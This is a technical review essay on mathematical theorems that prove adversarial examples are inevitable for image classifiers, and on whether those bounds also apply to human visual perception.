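# Whether Inevitability Theorems for Adversarial Examples Apply to Biological Perception

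## What do the inevitability theorems say, and why would they concern brains?

An adversarial example is an input that lies close to an ordinary one but that a classifier labels differently or wrongly. For example, *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, shows a picture of a peacock that an image-recognition network labels correctly, beside a copy that the same network labels a scorpion, although the changes are too slight for the eye to notice. Researchers first demonstrated such images in 2013. They have since proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken most of them, often quickly. That record led some mathematicians to ask whether the networks were at fault at all. From 2018 onwards they proved a series of inevitability theorems, which show that under stated conditions every classifier has adversarial examples for most of its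 inputs, however it is built or trained.

In these proofs, a classifier is any rule that assigns one label to each possible input, so the term is not limited to machines. A person who names each picture shown on a screen seems to follow such a rule. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) states that its bounds "apply to classifiers based on human perception as well". Yet people do not seem to mistake a peacock for a scorpion when a few pixel values change slightly. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) notes that the theorems suggest robust classifiers cannot exist, but that "we humans are an example of a classifier" with very good, though imperfect, resistance to small changes.

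The evidence for that resistance is weaker than it looks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that networks remain "nowhere near as robust as human vision", at least in the sense that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. An experiment in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) shows why that qualification matters. Three people looked at 2,629 small photographs, each altered so that a leading network mislabelled it. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have correctly named all 7,371 altered pictures that the network got right, their accuracy over the whole set would be about 90%. But the alterations were designed to fool a network, and nobody had searched for the change that would best mislead a person, which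 is the kind of change the theorems guarantee exists.

### Pictures as points

A digital picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel has one value for red, one for green and one for blue, here scaled from 0 to 1. A 32 by 32 pixel picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, has 3,072 numbers, and a 224 by 224 pixel picture has 150,528. With these numbers as coordinates, each picture is a single point in a space of n dimensions, where n, the ambient dimension, is the length of the list. All possible pictures of one size fill a cube with sides of length 1. Nearly all of them look like coloured static, which is what choosing each number at random produces.

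A classifier divides the cube into regions by giving every point exactly one label. The points labelled "peacock" make up one class region, the points labelled "scorpion" another, and boundaries run between them. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier this way, with no degree of confidence attached to the labels. The definition doesn't depend on neurons, layers or learning, which is why the theorems apply so broadly.

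The usual measure of closeness is ℓ2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The farthest corners of the cube are √n apart, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Salvatore and colleagues give a more useful comparison, which is that two points picked at random from the cube have an expected squared distance of n/6. For CIFAR-10 that is 512, so two such points typically lie about 23 apart, and a change of length 2 is short by comparison. But changes of nearly the same length can look very different. Shifting each of the 3,072 values by 8/255, a customary limit in tests of networks, adds only a faint grain over the whole image and moves the picture by 1.74, about as far as turning a single pixel from black to white, which moves it by 1.73.

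The theorems also need a data distribution, which describes how often each picture occurs. In a theorem, "most inputs" means most as weighted by that distribution. Static fills almost all of the cube, so a uniform distribution over the cube gives it nearly all the weight, while a distribution over photographs gives it almost none.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Researchers agree that an adversarial example must lie near an ordinary input. They disagree about what makes it a failure. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three. Write x for the original picture and x′ for the altered one, h for the classifier's label and c for the true label. Each definition compares h(x′) with something different:

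- Prediction change compares it with h(x), the classifier's own earlier label.
- Corrupted instance compares it with c(x), the true label of the original.
- Error region compares it with c(x′), the true label of the altered picture.

Suppose the original is a handwritten 3. An adversary may add a few specks, which leave it a 3, or two short strokes that close its loops and turn it into an 8.

| What happens to the 3 | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
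|---|---|---|---|
| Specks; the label goes from 3 to 8 | counts | counts | counts |
| Strokes make it an 8; the label goes from 3 to 8 | counts | counts | does not count |
| Strokes make it an 8; the label stays at 3 | does not count | does not count | counts |
| Specks; the label was 8 from the start and stays there | does not count | counts | counts |

The peacock is the same kind of case as the specks that move the label from 3 to 8, where all the definitions agree. When the strokes have made a real 8 and the classifier labels it 8, the classifier is correct, but this still counts as a failure under two of the definitions. Classifiers also make the opposite mistake in practice, keeping the same label when the picture has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes small changes that altered the label people gave but not the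 model's answer. Models more resistant to ordinary adversarial examples agreed with people less often on these pictures. One classifier, made resistant to changes to a few pixels, agreed with people 38% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline.

The definitions coincide when the classifier labels the original pictures correctly and nearby pictures always share a true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, say that accurate classifiers and small changes nearly satisfy both conditions, so the choice of definition matters little in practice. This is reasonable for very small changes but less safe for the changes a theorem guarantees, which may be large enough to turn a 3 into an 8.

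Diochnos and colleagues give an example where the gap is wide. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and a classifier answers "yes" when every bit on a fixed list is a one. The true rule has the same form but may use a different list. If the classifier's list has 20 bits and the true rule's has only 2, changing the classifier's answer takes about 10 flips on average, so the classifier looks robust when measured by prediction change. But it takes at most 3 flips to reach an input where the classifier and the true rule disagree.

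The choice of definition matters even more for a human observer, because in image recognition the true label is usually whatever people call the picture. If c is the observer's own judgement, then h and c agree everywhere, the error region is empty, and the observer is perfectly robust by that definition, whatever the geometry. Prediction change and corrupted instance can still count the same observer as vulnerable. The theorems also differ in the definition they use. Shafahi and colleagues compare the new label with the class that the original came from, and their result covers even a perfect classifier. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, bound the average distance to an existing set of errors, so their theorem does not apply when there are no errors.

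### Why most points lie near a boundary

The theorems rely on a geometric idea called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set of substantial probability. Bastounis and colleagues give an example that takes only a line or two of algebra.

Suppose the data are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The first coordinate, x₁, measures height above the equator. Points in the northern hemisphere, where x₁ is positive, belong to class A, and points in the southern hemisphere belong to class B. The classifier applies this rule exactly, so it makes no errors.

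Every point on the sphere satisfies x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ² = 1. No coordinate is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/n. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its average by a large factor, and here it gives

P(x₁² ≥ a) ≤ 1/(na).

If a = 1/√n, the chance that a point's height is above n^(−1/4) or below −n^(−1/4) is at most 1/√n. In 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of the points therefore have a height between −0.1 and 0.1, compared with only 10% on an ordinary globe. Markov's inequality gives a loose bound, and most points are even closer to the equator. By the approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use, the height of a random point in 10,000 dimensions is typically about 0.01, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. A step of about 0.01 is therefore enough to move a typical member of class A across the equator into class B.

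The boundary does not have to be an equator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define the concentration function as the largest probability that can lie farther than ε from a set containing at least half the total probability. On high-dimensional spheres, this value falls exponentially as ε grows, whatever the shape of the set. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises the earlier work as showing that when a sphere, ball or cube is divided into a few sizeable parts, most points are close to a point in another part.

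It is easy to read too much into the hemisphere example, though. Its classifier is perfect, so when a point crosses the equator, its true class changes and the new label is correct. Nearly every point is therefore vulnerable under the prediction-change definition, but none is under the error-region definition, which requires the new label to be wrong. The example also assumes that points are spread evenly over a sphere, which simplifies the algebra but may not describe photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the sphere results "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

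### Existence, prevalence, visibility and findability

"Adversarial examples are inevitable" can mean at least four things, and readers often take a proof of one for a proof of the others.

The weakest claim is existence, which says that some input has a close neighbour with a different label. This holds for any classifier that uses more than one label on a fine-grained set of pictures. If a photograph of a cat is blended into one of a dog over a thousand frames, and the labels start at "cat" and end at "dog", then two adjacent frames must get different labels. This is also true when humans do the labelling, and nobody finds it troubling.

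Prevalence is the claim that most inputs have such a neighbour, and it is what makes the theorems important. Shafahi and colleagues prove prevalence and existence in separate theorems. The existence theorem, which shows only that a class contains some vulnerable point, requires a weaker condition.

Visibility concerns whether anyone would notice the change. Dai and Gifford observe that researchers often use the size of a change as a proxy for its perceptibility, because perceptibility is hard to define. In a theorem, "small" usually means small relative to the typical distance between two images, which is a poor guide to how a change looks, as the examples of the white speck and the faint grain showed. When Dai and Gifford apply their own bounds to human vision, they interpret them as covering changes that are small by this measure but easy to see.

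Findability is the claim that someone can locate the change. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random points. But a search using the network's gradients (the directions in which its output changes fastest) found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Random trials would almost never have found these errors. Bastounis and colleagues explain that random changes generally make poor attacks because, in high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the harmful one. People's ability to see well through grain and glare is therefore weak evidence against the theorems.

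Access to the gradients makes the search practical, but not always easy. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. For some data distributions, however, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that run in polynomial time, a standard benchmark of efficiency. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, builds a framework on the difference between whether errors exist and whether they can be found efficiently. A model may have many errors at a given distance that a particular procedure cannot efficiently reach. Experimenters have no gradients to follow when they test a person, so they could fail for years to find changes that fool people, even if a theorem guaranteed that such changes exist.

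The inevitability theorems concern whether adversarial examples exist and how common they are, and even these conclusions rest on assumptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues object that researchers rarely test these assumptions against data. One assumption is that the data are spread out. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues requires that no class be too concentrated in a small part of the cube of possible images, and Pal and colleagues show that robust classifiers can exist when classes are concentrated in well-separated regions. Dai and Gifford avoid this assumption by counting all possible images equally, but this makes their result mostly about static.

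It is also unclear what dimension means for an eye. The proofs use the number of values in the input, which could be the number of pixels on the monitor, the number of receptors in the retina or something much smaller. The distance measure matters too, since ℓ2 distance gives a pixel at the edge of view the same weight as one at the centre of gaze, although people see less detail at the edge. Finally, the proofs assume that the classifier is a fixed function with one label per picture, and those about errors assume a fixed error region, but a person who sees the same faint picture twice may give two different answers.

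## How do the proofs show that every classifier is vulnerable?

The proofs all measure how much of the input space lies near some set of inputs. The set may be the classifier's errors, or all the inputs with a label other than "peacock". Adding every point within distance ε of the set gives its ε-expansion. If the expansion fills nearly the whole space while ε is still small, nearly every input is close to the set. An isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum size for the expansion. The oldest one concerns ordinary space, where a ball has the least surface of all bodies with the same volume, so a small expansion adds less volume to a ball than to any other body of that volume.

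The minimum depends on the size of the set and holds for every shape. Applying it to a network or a person therefore requires knowing how much of the space lies on each side of the boundaries, but not where the boundaries are.

### Two spheres and a small error region

Gilmer and colleagues proved their theorem for the task with two spheres. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one 1.3, a point is equally likely to come from either, and the classifier has to say which. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem limits the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error, and the limit is of order

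Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ⁻¹ is the reverse lookup, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The proof starts by finding the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from other points. Suppose that errors must cover 1% of the sphere. Scattering them makes more points vulnerable, because each error has its own neighbourhood of nearby points. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman showed in 1977 that the best arrangement is a spherical cap, a single round patch centred on a pole. Any other error region of the same size lies closer to the average point, so an upper limit on that distance for the cap holds for every classifier with the same error rate.

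The next step is to find the edge of the cap. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98, very close to the pole. In n dimensions, the height of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap covering a share μ of the surface begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. In 500 dimensions, the 1% cap begins at a height of 0.10, so it extends from the pole almost to the equator.

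Typical points lie close to the equator, where the surface runs almost parallel to the axis, so their distance from the cap's edge is about equal to the difference in height. Heights average zero, so the average distance is about the height of the edge. With 1% errors, this is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, in 500 dimensions, and about 0.002 in a million dimensions. Two random points are about 1.4 apart in both cases. Gilmer and colleagues checked the normal approximation by sampling a million points and measuring their distances to actual caps, and the results closely matched the approximation.

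Greater accuracy helps very little. In 500 dimensions, lowering the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit from 0.10 to about 0.23, and lowering it to 10⁻²⁰ raises the limit only to about 0.4.

The trained network from the previous section made no errors on the random points tested, but errors lay an average of 0.18 away. The search that found them kept every point on the inner sphere, so the true class never changed and the errors were real. If the network's error rate was one in ten million or less, the average distance could have been 0.23 or more under the theorem. The network was thus somewhat more vulnerable than the geometry required. Vulnerability also depended on the number of dimensions. With fewer than 100, the same search found no errors in the trained networks, although they may have had some.

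Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks in 500 dimensions, using three designs and five sizes of training set. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theorem's upper limit for that rate, whatever the design.

The theorem leaves a gap for classifiers with no errors, and such classifiers can exist. Gilmer and colleagues built a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) centred on the origin. Given unlimited training data, its boundary settled between the two spheres in all 500 directions, so it made no errors. Trained on a million points, it had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but its boundary was misplaced in 325 of the 500 directions and adversarial examples existed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe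 Gilmer's paper as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. The theorem does not show this, since Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) grows without limit as μ approaches zero, and the error-free network is a counterexample.

### From the sphere to the cube of images

Shafahi and colleagues closed this gap by expanding the set of all inputs that the classifier labels as something other than the class in question. Unlike the set of errors, this set exists even when the classifier is perfect.

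The proof starts with a sphere of radius 1. If a class covers at most half of the sphere, the other labels cover at least half. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of those other labels, measured along the surface, cover at least as much of the sphere as the points within ε of a hemisphere. The points farther than ε from every other label therefore cover at most a fraction √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere, where n is the number of dimensions. For 150,528 dimensions and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.03%.

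Pictures fill a cube and not a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues proved a second theorem for the cube. It uses the density bound, U_c, which is the highest value of a class's probability density relative to an even spread. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a class c whose region fills at most half of the cube. At most one class can fail this condition.
2. All the other labels together then fill at least half of the cube.
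3. Expand that half by ε in ℓ2 distance. The expansion has a volume of at least 1 − exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
4. The leftover volume is the safe zone, where pictures have the label c and no other label lies within ε. It is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
5. The density of class c is nowhere above U_c, so the safe zone holds at most U_c times its volume of the class's probability.
6. Subtract this from 1. With probability at least 1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε), a picture from class c is exposed, meaning that it is already mislabelled or lies within ε of a picture with another label.

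Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof gives exp(−πε²), and that the exp(−2πε²) in the published statement of the theorem is a misprint. The misprinted term would make the guarantee stronger.

Step 3 is the hard one because the shape that expands least in a cube depends on its volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a result about normal distributions. Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974 that if every coordinate is an independent standard normal variable, half-spaces, which have a flat boundary, expand least among sets of equal probability. So if a set has probability Φ(a), its expansion by t has probability at least Φ(a + t).

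Applying Φ to each coordinate turns a normal variable into one spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it maps the normal space to the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the mapping shrinks every distance to at most about 0.4 of its original length. Points within about 2.5ε of each other in the normal space therefore end up within ε of each other in the cube. For a set that fills half the volume, a = 0, so its expansion has a volume of at least Φ(2.5ε), and a standard estimate of Φ gives the formula in step 3.

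With U_c = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3%. It does not depend on the number of dimensions, so over 99% of points are exposed in a cube of any dimension. Two random pictures with 150,528 values lie about 158 apart, so a step of 1 is very short. Spread evenly over the picture, it changes each value by 0.0026, less than the 1/255 (about 0.0039) between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

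An example shows why the typical distance to the boundary does not depend on the dimension. Suppose a classifier calls a picture with n values "bright" if they average more than 0.5, and "dark" otherwise. The distance from a picture to the boundary is √n times the gap between its average and 0.5. In random static, the average becomes steadier as n grows, and the gap is typically about 0.29/√n. The factors of √n cancel, so the typical distance is about 0.29 for pictures of any size. The cube gets bigger with n, so this distance shrinks relative to it.

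### What the density bound does

The 99.3% figure assumes U_c = 1, which means that the class is spread evenly over the entire cube and overlaps completely with any other class. The classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class, so it must mislabel at least half of the class's pictures even without an adversary. A perfect classifier is possible only if the classes do not overlap. If two classes evenly fill opposite halves of the cube, then U_c = 2, and by the theorem at least 98.6% of each class is still vulnerable at ε = 1.

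With ten classes of equal size, U_c is 10 and the simple formula gives 93%. That formula is for regions that fill half the cube, but each region here fills only a tenth. Using the correct starting volume in step 3 raises the figure to 99.9%. More classes leave less room between boundaries, which makes a classifier easier to fool.

The density bound can also make the theorem's guarantee vacuous. Suppose all the values in a dark picture are below 0.5 and all the values in a bright picture are above it, with each class spread evenly over its range. Each class then fills a smaller cube with sides of 1/2, and U_c is 2ⁿ. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, that is about 10⁹²⁵. The theorem then guarantees only that a probability is at least some negative number until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance of about 23 between random pictures in the full cube.

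The theorem correctly gives no guarantee of vulnerability here, because a robust classifier exists. The rule about average brightness sorts these classes without error, and a typical dark picture lies a distance of about 14 from the boundary. In thousands of dimensions, even halving the range of every value is enough to escape the guarantee. Only data can show whether photographs resemble the evenly spread classes or the dark and bright ones.

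The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Shafahi and colleagues proved a version that counts how many values change, whatever the size of each change. With U_c = 1, changing 900 of 150,528 values, or 0.6%, is enough to make 99% of the class vulnerable. But if distance means the largest change to any one value, the guarantee for the cube becomes weak. For example, a classifier could sort pictures by whether a single corner value is above 0.5. Random pictures are on average 0.25 from its boundary, both in ℓ2 distance and by largest change. In ℓ2 distance that is tiny compared with 158, the typical distance between two random pictures, but as a change to one value it is a quarter of the full range.

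### Pictures made from hidden variables

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) avoids the density bound by assuming that a generator produces each picture. The generator is a function that turns d independent standard normal variables into a picture, as many image-generating networks do. These hidden variables may control, for example, the shape of an object or the lighting. The main assumption is that the generator is smooth. In the simplest version, a change of length t in the hidden variables moves the picture by at most L times t, for some constant L.

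A classifier that labels pictures also labels the hidden variables, since each list of variables produces one picture and so gets that picture's label. This divides the hidden space into regions, and the result about half-spaces applies there directly. Most lists lie close to a list with another label, and smoothness turns that short step into a short step between pictures. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share that have a differently labelled picture within distance η is at least

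1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L this is 83%. To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues rescale the pictures so that their average length (the ℓ2 distance from the origin) matches that of the hidden lists, which is about √d. If L is 1, a step of 2L is about a fifth of a picture's length when d is 100, and a fiftieth when d is 10,000. The result is therefore alarming only when the generator is smooth (small L) and has many hidden variables (large d).

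This theorem improves on the cube theorem in two respects. It allows the generator's pictures to lie on a thin sheet with no volume, where U_c would be infinite and the cube theorem would give no useful bound. It also ensures that the altered picture is one the generator can produce, not just an arbitrary point in the cube. Because the theorem uses the prediction-change definition, it applies even to a classifier that makes no errors.

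In the full formula, the minimum share of exposed pictures rises with the number of classes. When all classes are equally common and η = L, at least 68% of pictures are exposed with two classes, 89% with ten and 98% with a thousand.

If the generator stretches every distance by exactly L, a classifier with a flat boundary in the hidden space reaches the bound, so no classifier can be more robust. Classifiers with many scattered regions are less robust. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard, where almost every point is close to a square of the other colour.

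Another theorem in the paper covers two classifiers that mostly agree, such as two networks or a person and a network. Suppose they give the same label to 95% of the generated pictures, and no label covers more than 45% of them. Then each of at least 73% of the pictures has a change no longer than 2L that alters both classifiers' answers. This is consistent with the peacock that only a network mistakes for a scorpion, because the theorem shows only that a shared change exists, and an attacker searching the network may find a different one.

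Fawzi and colleagues accept that their result covers human vision. They conclude that either small changes can fool people on any classification task, or no smooth generator with many hidden variables describes natural images. The proof is compatible with both, so choosing between them takes evidence about images or about people. They saw no conflict with human robustness for the generators of the time, which had about 100 hidden variables. For CIFAR-10, they estimated that changes of a tenth of an image's length would be enough to change the classification of a quarter of the images, so an observer could still be fairly robust.

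The result still holds if the generator only approximates the real distribution of images, but the limit on the average distance grows by at most the approximation error.

### Spaces where everything is close to everything

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves vulnerability without finding a worst-case shape. The proof needs only the concentration function, which gives the largest probability that can lie beyond a given distance from a set containing at least half of the total probability. If this function falls quickly as the distance grows, any classifier with some errors is vulnerable.

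The concentration function describes sets that hold at least half the total probability, but an error region may hold only 1%. Mahloujifar and colleagues handle these smaller regions with a proof by contradiction. They choose a distance b₁ at which the concentration function is smaller than the error region's probability, μ, and suppose that at least half of the inputs are farther than b₁ from every error. Expanding the set of those inputs by b₁ would leave out less than μ of the total probability, which is too little to contain the whole error region. Some error would therefore lie within b₁ of one of those inputs, contradicting the assumption. So more than half of the inputs must lie within b₁ of an error.

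The concentration function then applies directly to this larger set, so expanding the set by a second distance, b₂, leaves out only a small share γ of inputs. An adversary who can move inputs by b₁ + b₂ can therefore turn all but that share into errors.

The paper gives exact distances for normal Lévy families. These are sequences of spaces, one for each n, in which the concentration function at distance b is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂. At least 1 − γ of the inputs then lie within any distance greater than

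(√ln(k₁/μ) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂n)

of an error. The published theorem puts both logarithms under one square root, which gives a smaller distance, but its proof supports only the sum of two roots.

There are many such families, including uniform distributions on spheres, cubes and balls, normal distributions, and the set of all orderings of n objects. Every distribution with independent coordinates also qualifies, if distance is the share of coordinates that differ. Because the general formula covers all these families, it is less precise than an argument made for one of them. On a sphere in 500 dimensions with a 1% error rate, the general formula puts 99% of points within about 0.26 of an error, while the argument with caps gives 0.21.

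The 1/√n in the formula applies when distances are scaled so that typical ones stay near 1 as n grows. The cube of images has a diagonal of √n, so on its scale the formula's distance becomes a constant, which agrees with the step of length 1 in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues class this work among the results that apply only to imperfect classifiers. That is true of its main theorems, but an appendix proves a version for changes of label that holds even if the classifier makes no errors, provided no single label covers almost all inputs.

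### Just above the natural noise

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) expresses the same idea in terms of how much the members of a class vary. It starts from a toy problem that Tsipras and colleagues devised, in which an input has one strong feature, which indicates the right class 70% of the time, and thousands of weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other. A single weak feature is nearly useless for identifying the class, but the average of all 10,000 identifies it 99.997% of the time.

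An adversary now shifts every weak feature by 0.08 towards the other class. This shift is less than a tenth of each feature's random variation, but it makes the average of the weak features indicate the wrong class almost every time. A classifier can avoid this by ignoring the weak features, but its accuracy then falls to 70%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 2.3% accuracy when an adversary can make shifts of this size.

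Dohmatob extended the result to a large group of distributions. Each class must satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which means that its distribution P can be turned into any other distribution ν by moving probability a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2·KL(ν‖P)). Here KL is a standard measure of how far ν departs from P, and the constant σ acts as the natural noise level in the class.

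To apply the inequality to errors, let ν be the class restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which have a share μ of the class's probability. KL is then exactly ln(1/μ), so moving the whole class into the error set takes a root-mean-square movement of at most σ√(2·ln(1/μ)). This bound is the critical distance in Dohmatob's theorem. If an adversary can move inputs farther than this by an amount t, the share of the class that stays correctly labelled is at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)).

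If a classifier mislabels 1% of a class, the critical distance is about 3σ. At most about 15% of the class can stay correctly classified under every perturbation of up to 5σ, and at most about 1% under every perturbation of up to 6σ. For comparison, if the class is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each of 3,072 directions, two of its members are typically 78σ apart.

The noise level σ has to cover the direction in which the class varies most. If members of a class differ greatly in brightness and only slightly in other ways, σ is large, and so is the guaranteed distance. A change "slightly above the noise" can therefore be large and easy to see.

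Several of the earlier settings correspond to particular values of σ: 1/√(n − 1) for a sphere of radius 1, about 0.4 for an evenly filled cube, and L for a smooth generator fed with standard normal variables. The match is not exact, because Dohmatob requires the classifier to make some errors on the class, whereas Shafahi and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues do not. Dohmatob also states a version that measures distance by the largest change to any one value, in which the distance shrinks by a factor of √n. That version cannot hold in general, because if a classifier depends on only one value, as in the earlier example, spreading a change over the other values does not change its output.

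### Results that restrict the classifier

All the theorems so far make assumptions about the data and almost none about the classifier, which is why they might apply to a brain. Another group of results does the reverse. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) fixes any single input and then draws the network at random. For a picture with 150,528 values and a suitable fully connected network, there is at least a 99% chance that some change of 3.4% of the picture's length as a vector reverses the sign of the output, unless the output was already zero.

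The proof again uses an isoperimetric inequality, but for the set of all rotations. In the networks that Daniely studies, rotating the random weights of the first layer gives another, equally likely network. Rotating the picture slightly therefore has the same effect as switching to a slightly different network, and most networks are close to one that gives the opposite answer. Nothing suggests that evolution and experience produce visual systems at random in this way, so the theorem gives no reason to think brains are vulnerable.

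The same goes for the earlier work on random fully connected networks that Daniely extends, for theorems about trained two-layer networks, and for older limits on linear and quadratic classifiers, which Fawzi and colleagues contrast with their own. These results help explain why artificial networks are fragile, but they need not apply to other kinds of observers.

The table lists the theorems that hold for any classifier. In each row, μ is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong, measured over the whole distribution or sphere, except in Dohmatob's theorem, where it is measured within the class. "Exposed" means already mislabelled or, for Fawzi and colleagues, simply within reach of another label.

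| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Must the classifier make errors? | Distance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over a sphere of radius 1 | Yes | About Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n | The average distance to an error is no greater than this |
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | Class density at most V_c times an even spread; class region at most half the sphere | No | ε, along the surface | At least 1 − V_c·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the class is exposed |
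| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Class density at most U_c times an even spread; class region at most half the cube | No | ε, in ℓ2 distance | At least 1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the class is exposed |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A generator with smoothness constant L, fed with normal variables; no label covers more than half the pictures | No | η, between pictures | At least 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)) of pictures are exposed |
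| Mahloujifar and colleagues | A normal Lévy family with constants k₁ and k₂ | Yes, except in the version for changes of label | Just over (√ln(k₁/μ) + √ln(k₁/γ))/√(k₂n) | At least 1 − γ of inputs are this close to an error |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies Talagrand's inequality with noise level σ | Yes | σ√(2·ln(1/μ)) + t | At most exp(−t²/(2σ²)) of the class stays correctly labelled |

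## Does a bound that assumes nothing about natural images bind human observers?

Each theorem in the table above assumes something about how the data are distributed, so a critic can always object that photographs are distributed differently. Dai and Gifford proved a bound that avoids this objection by counting every possible picture equally, and they apply it to people. Their conference version, *Fundamental Limits on the Robustness of Image Classifiers* (2023), includes the same theorem but has a milder title.

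### Counting changed values

A digital picture stores each value with a limited number of bits. Eight bits allow 256 levels, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so there are 256^150,528 such pictures, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Dai and Gifford treat each picture as a vertex of a Hamming graph, in which an edge joins two pictures that differ in exactly one value. The number of steps between two pictures is the number of values in which they differ. Each picture has about 38 million immediate neighbours, because any of its 150,528 values can change to any of 255 other levels.

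Sets grow quickly on such a graph. Of the 512 black-and-white pictures with nine pixels, 10 lie within one step of any given picture (counting the picture itself), 46 within two and 130 within three. An isoperimetric inequality that Harper published in 1999 gives the minimum growth for any set of vertices, much as the inequalities in the previous section do for spheres and cubes.

The theorem covers what Dai and Gifford call "interesting" classes, which contain at least one picture and at most half of all pictures. They chose the name because a larger class must consist largely of static. With n again standing for the number of values in a picture, the theorem states that for any c > 0, fewer than a share

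2·exp(−2c²)

of the pictures in an interesting class keep their label under every change to c√n + 2 values or fewer.

For half of a class, c is 0.83, and the limit for a 224 by 224 picture is 325 values, or 0.2% of the total. The proof for this case is short:

1. Call a picture safe if no change to 325 or fewer values takes it out of its class.
2. Expand the set of safe pictures by 325 steps. By the definition of "safe", the expanded set still lies inside the class.
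3. By Harper's inequality, an expansion of this size more than doubles any set, provided the result holds at most half of all pictures.
4. The safe pictures therefore make up less than half of the class.

The argument also works for very small classes. In the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, a small class can have a very high density bound, which weakens the guarantee. This argument gives every picture in the class equal weight, and a small set has more boundary relative to its size than a large one.

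Counting whole pixels instead of separate colour values gives a limit of 188 pixels, fewer than one row of the picture. The limits grow in proportion to the picture's width, but the number of values grows with its square, so in a picture ten times as wide, 3,232 values are enough, or 0.02% of the total.

Dai and Gifford prove a separate bound for ℓ2 distance using the continuous cube. They surround each digital picture with a small cell, pick a random point in the cell, find a nearby point that belongs to another class, and move to the digital picture whose cell contains it. For half of an interesting class, the middle step has a length of at most 1.67, and the first and last moves add at most 1.52 each. With 8 bits per value, the total is therefore at most 4.7, while two random pictures are typically 158 apart. With 16 bits, the first and last moves become negligible and the bound falls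 to 1.68, slightly less than the distance between two pictures that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other. Both bounds could be tighter, because the proof drops a factor of about 2.5 from its isoperimetric inequality. Restoring it lowers the 8-bit bound to 3.7.

### How much stronger could the bound be?

Dai and Gifford show that no universal bound on the number of changed values can be much stronger than theirs. They use the rule from the previous section that calls a picture bright or dark according to its average value. They prove that at least half of the dark pictures keep their label no matter which 46 values are changed or how.

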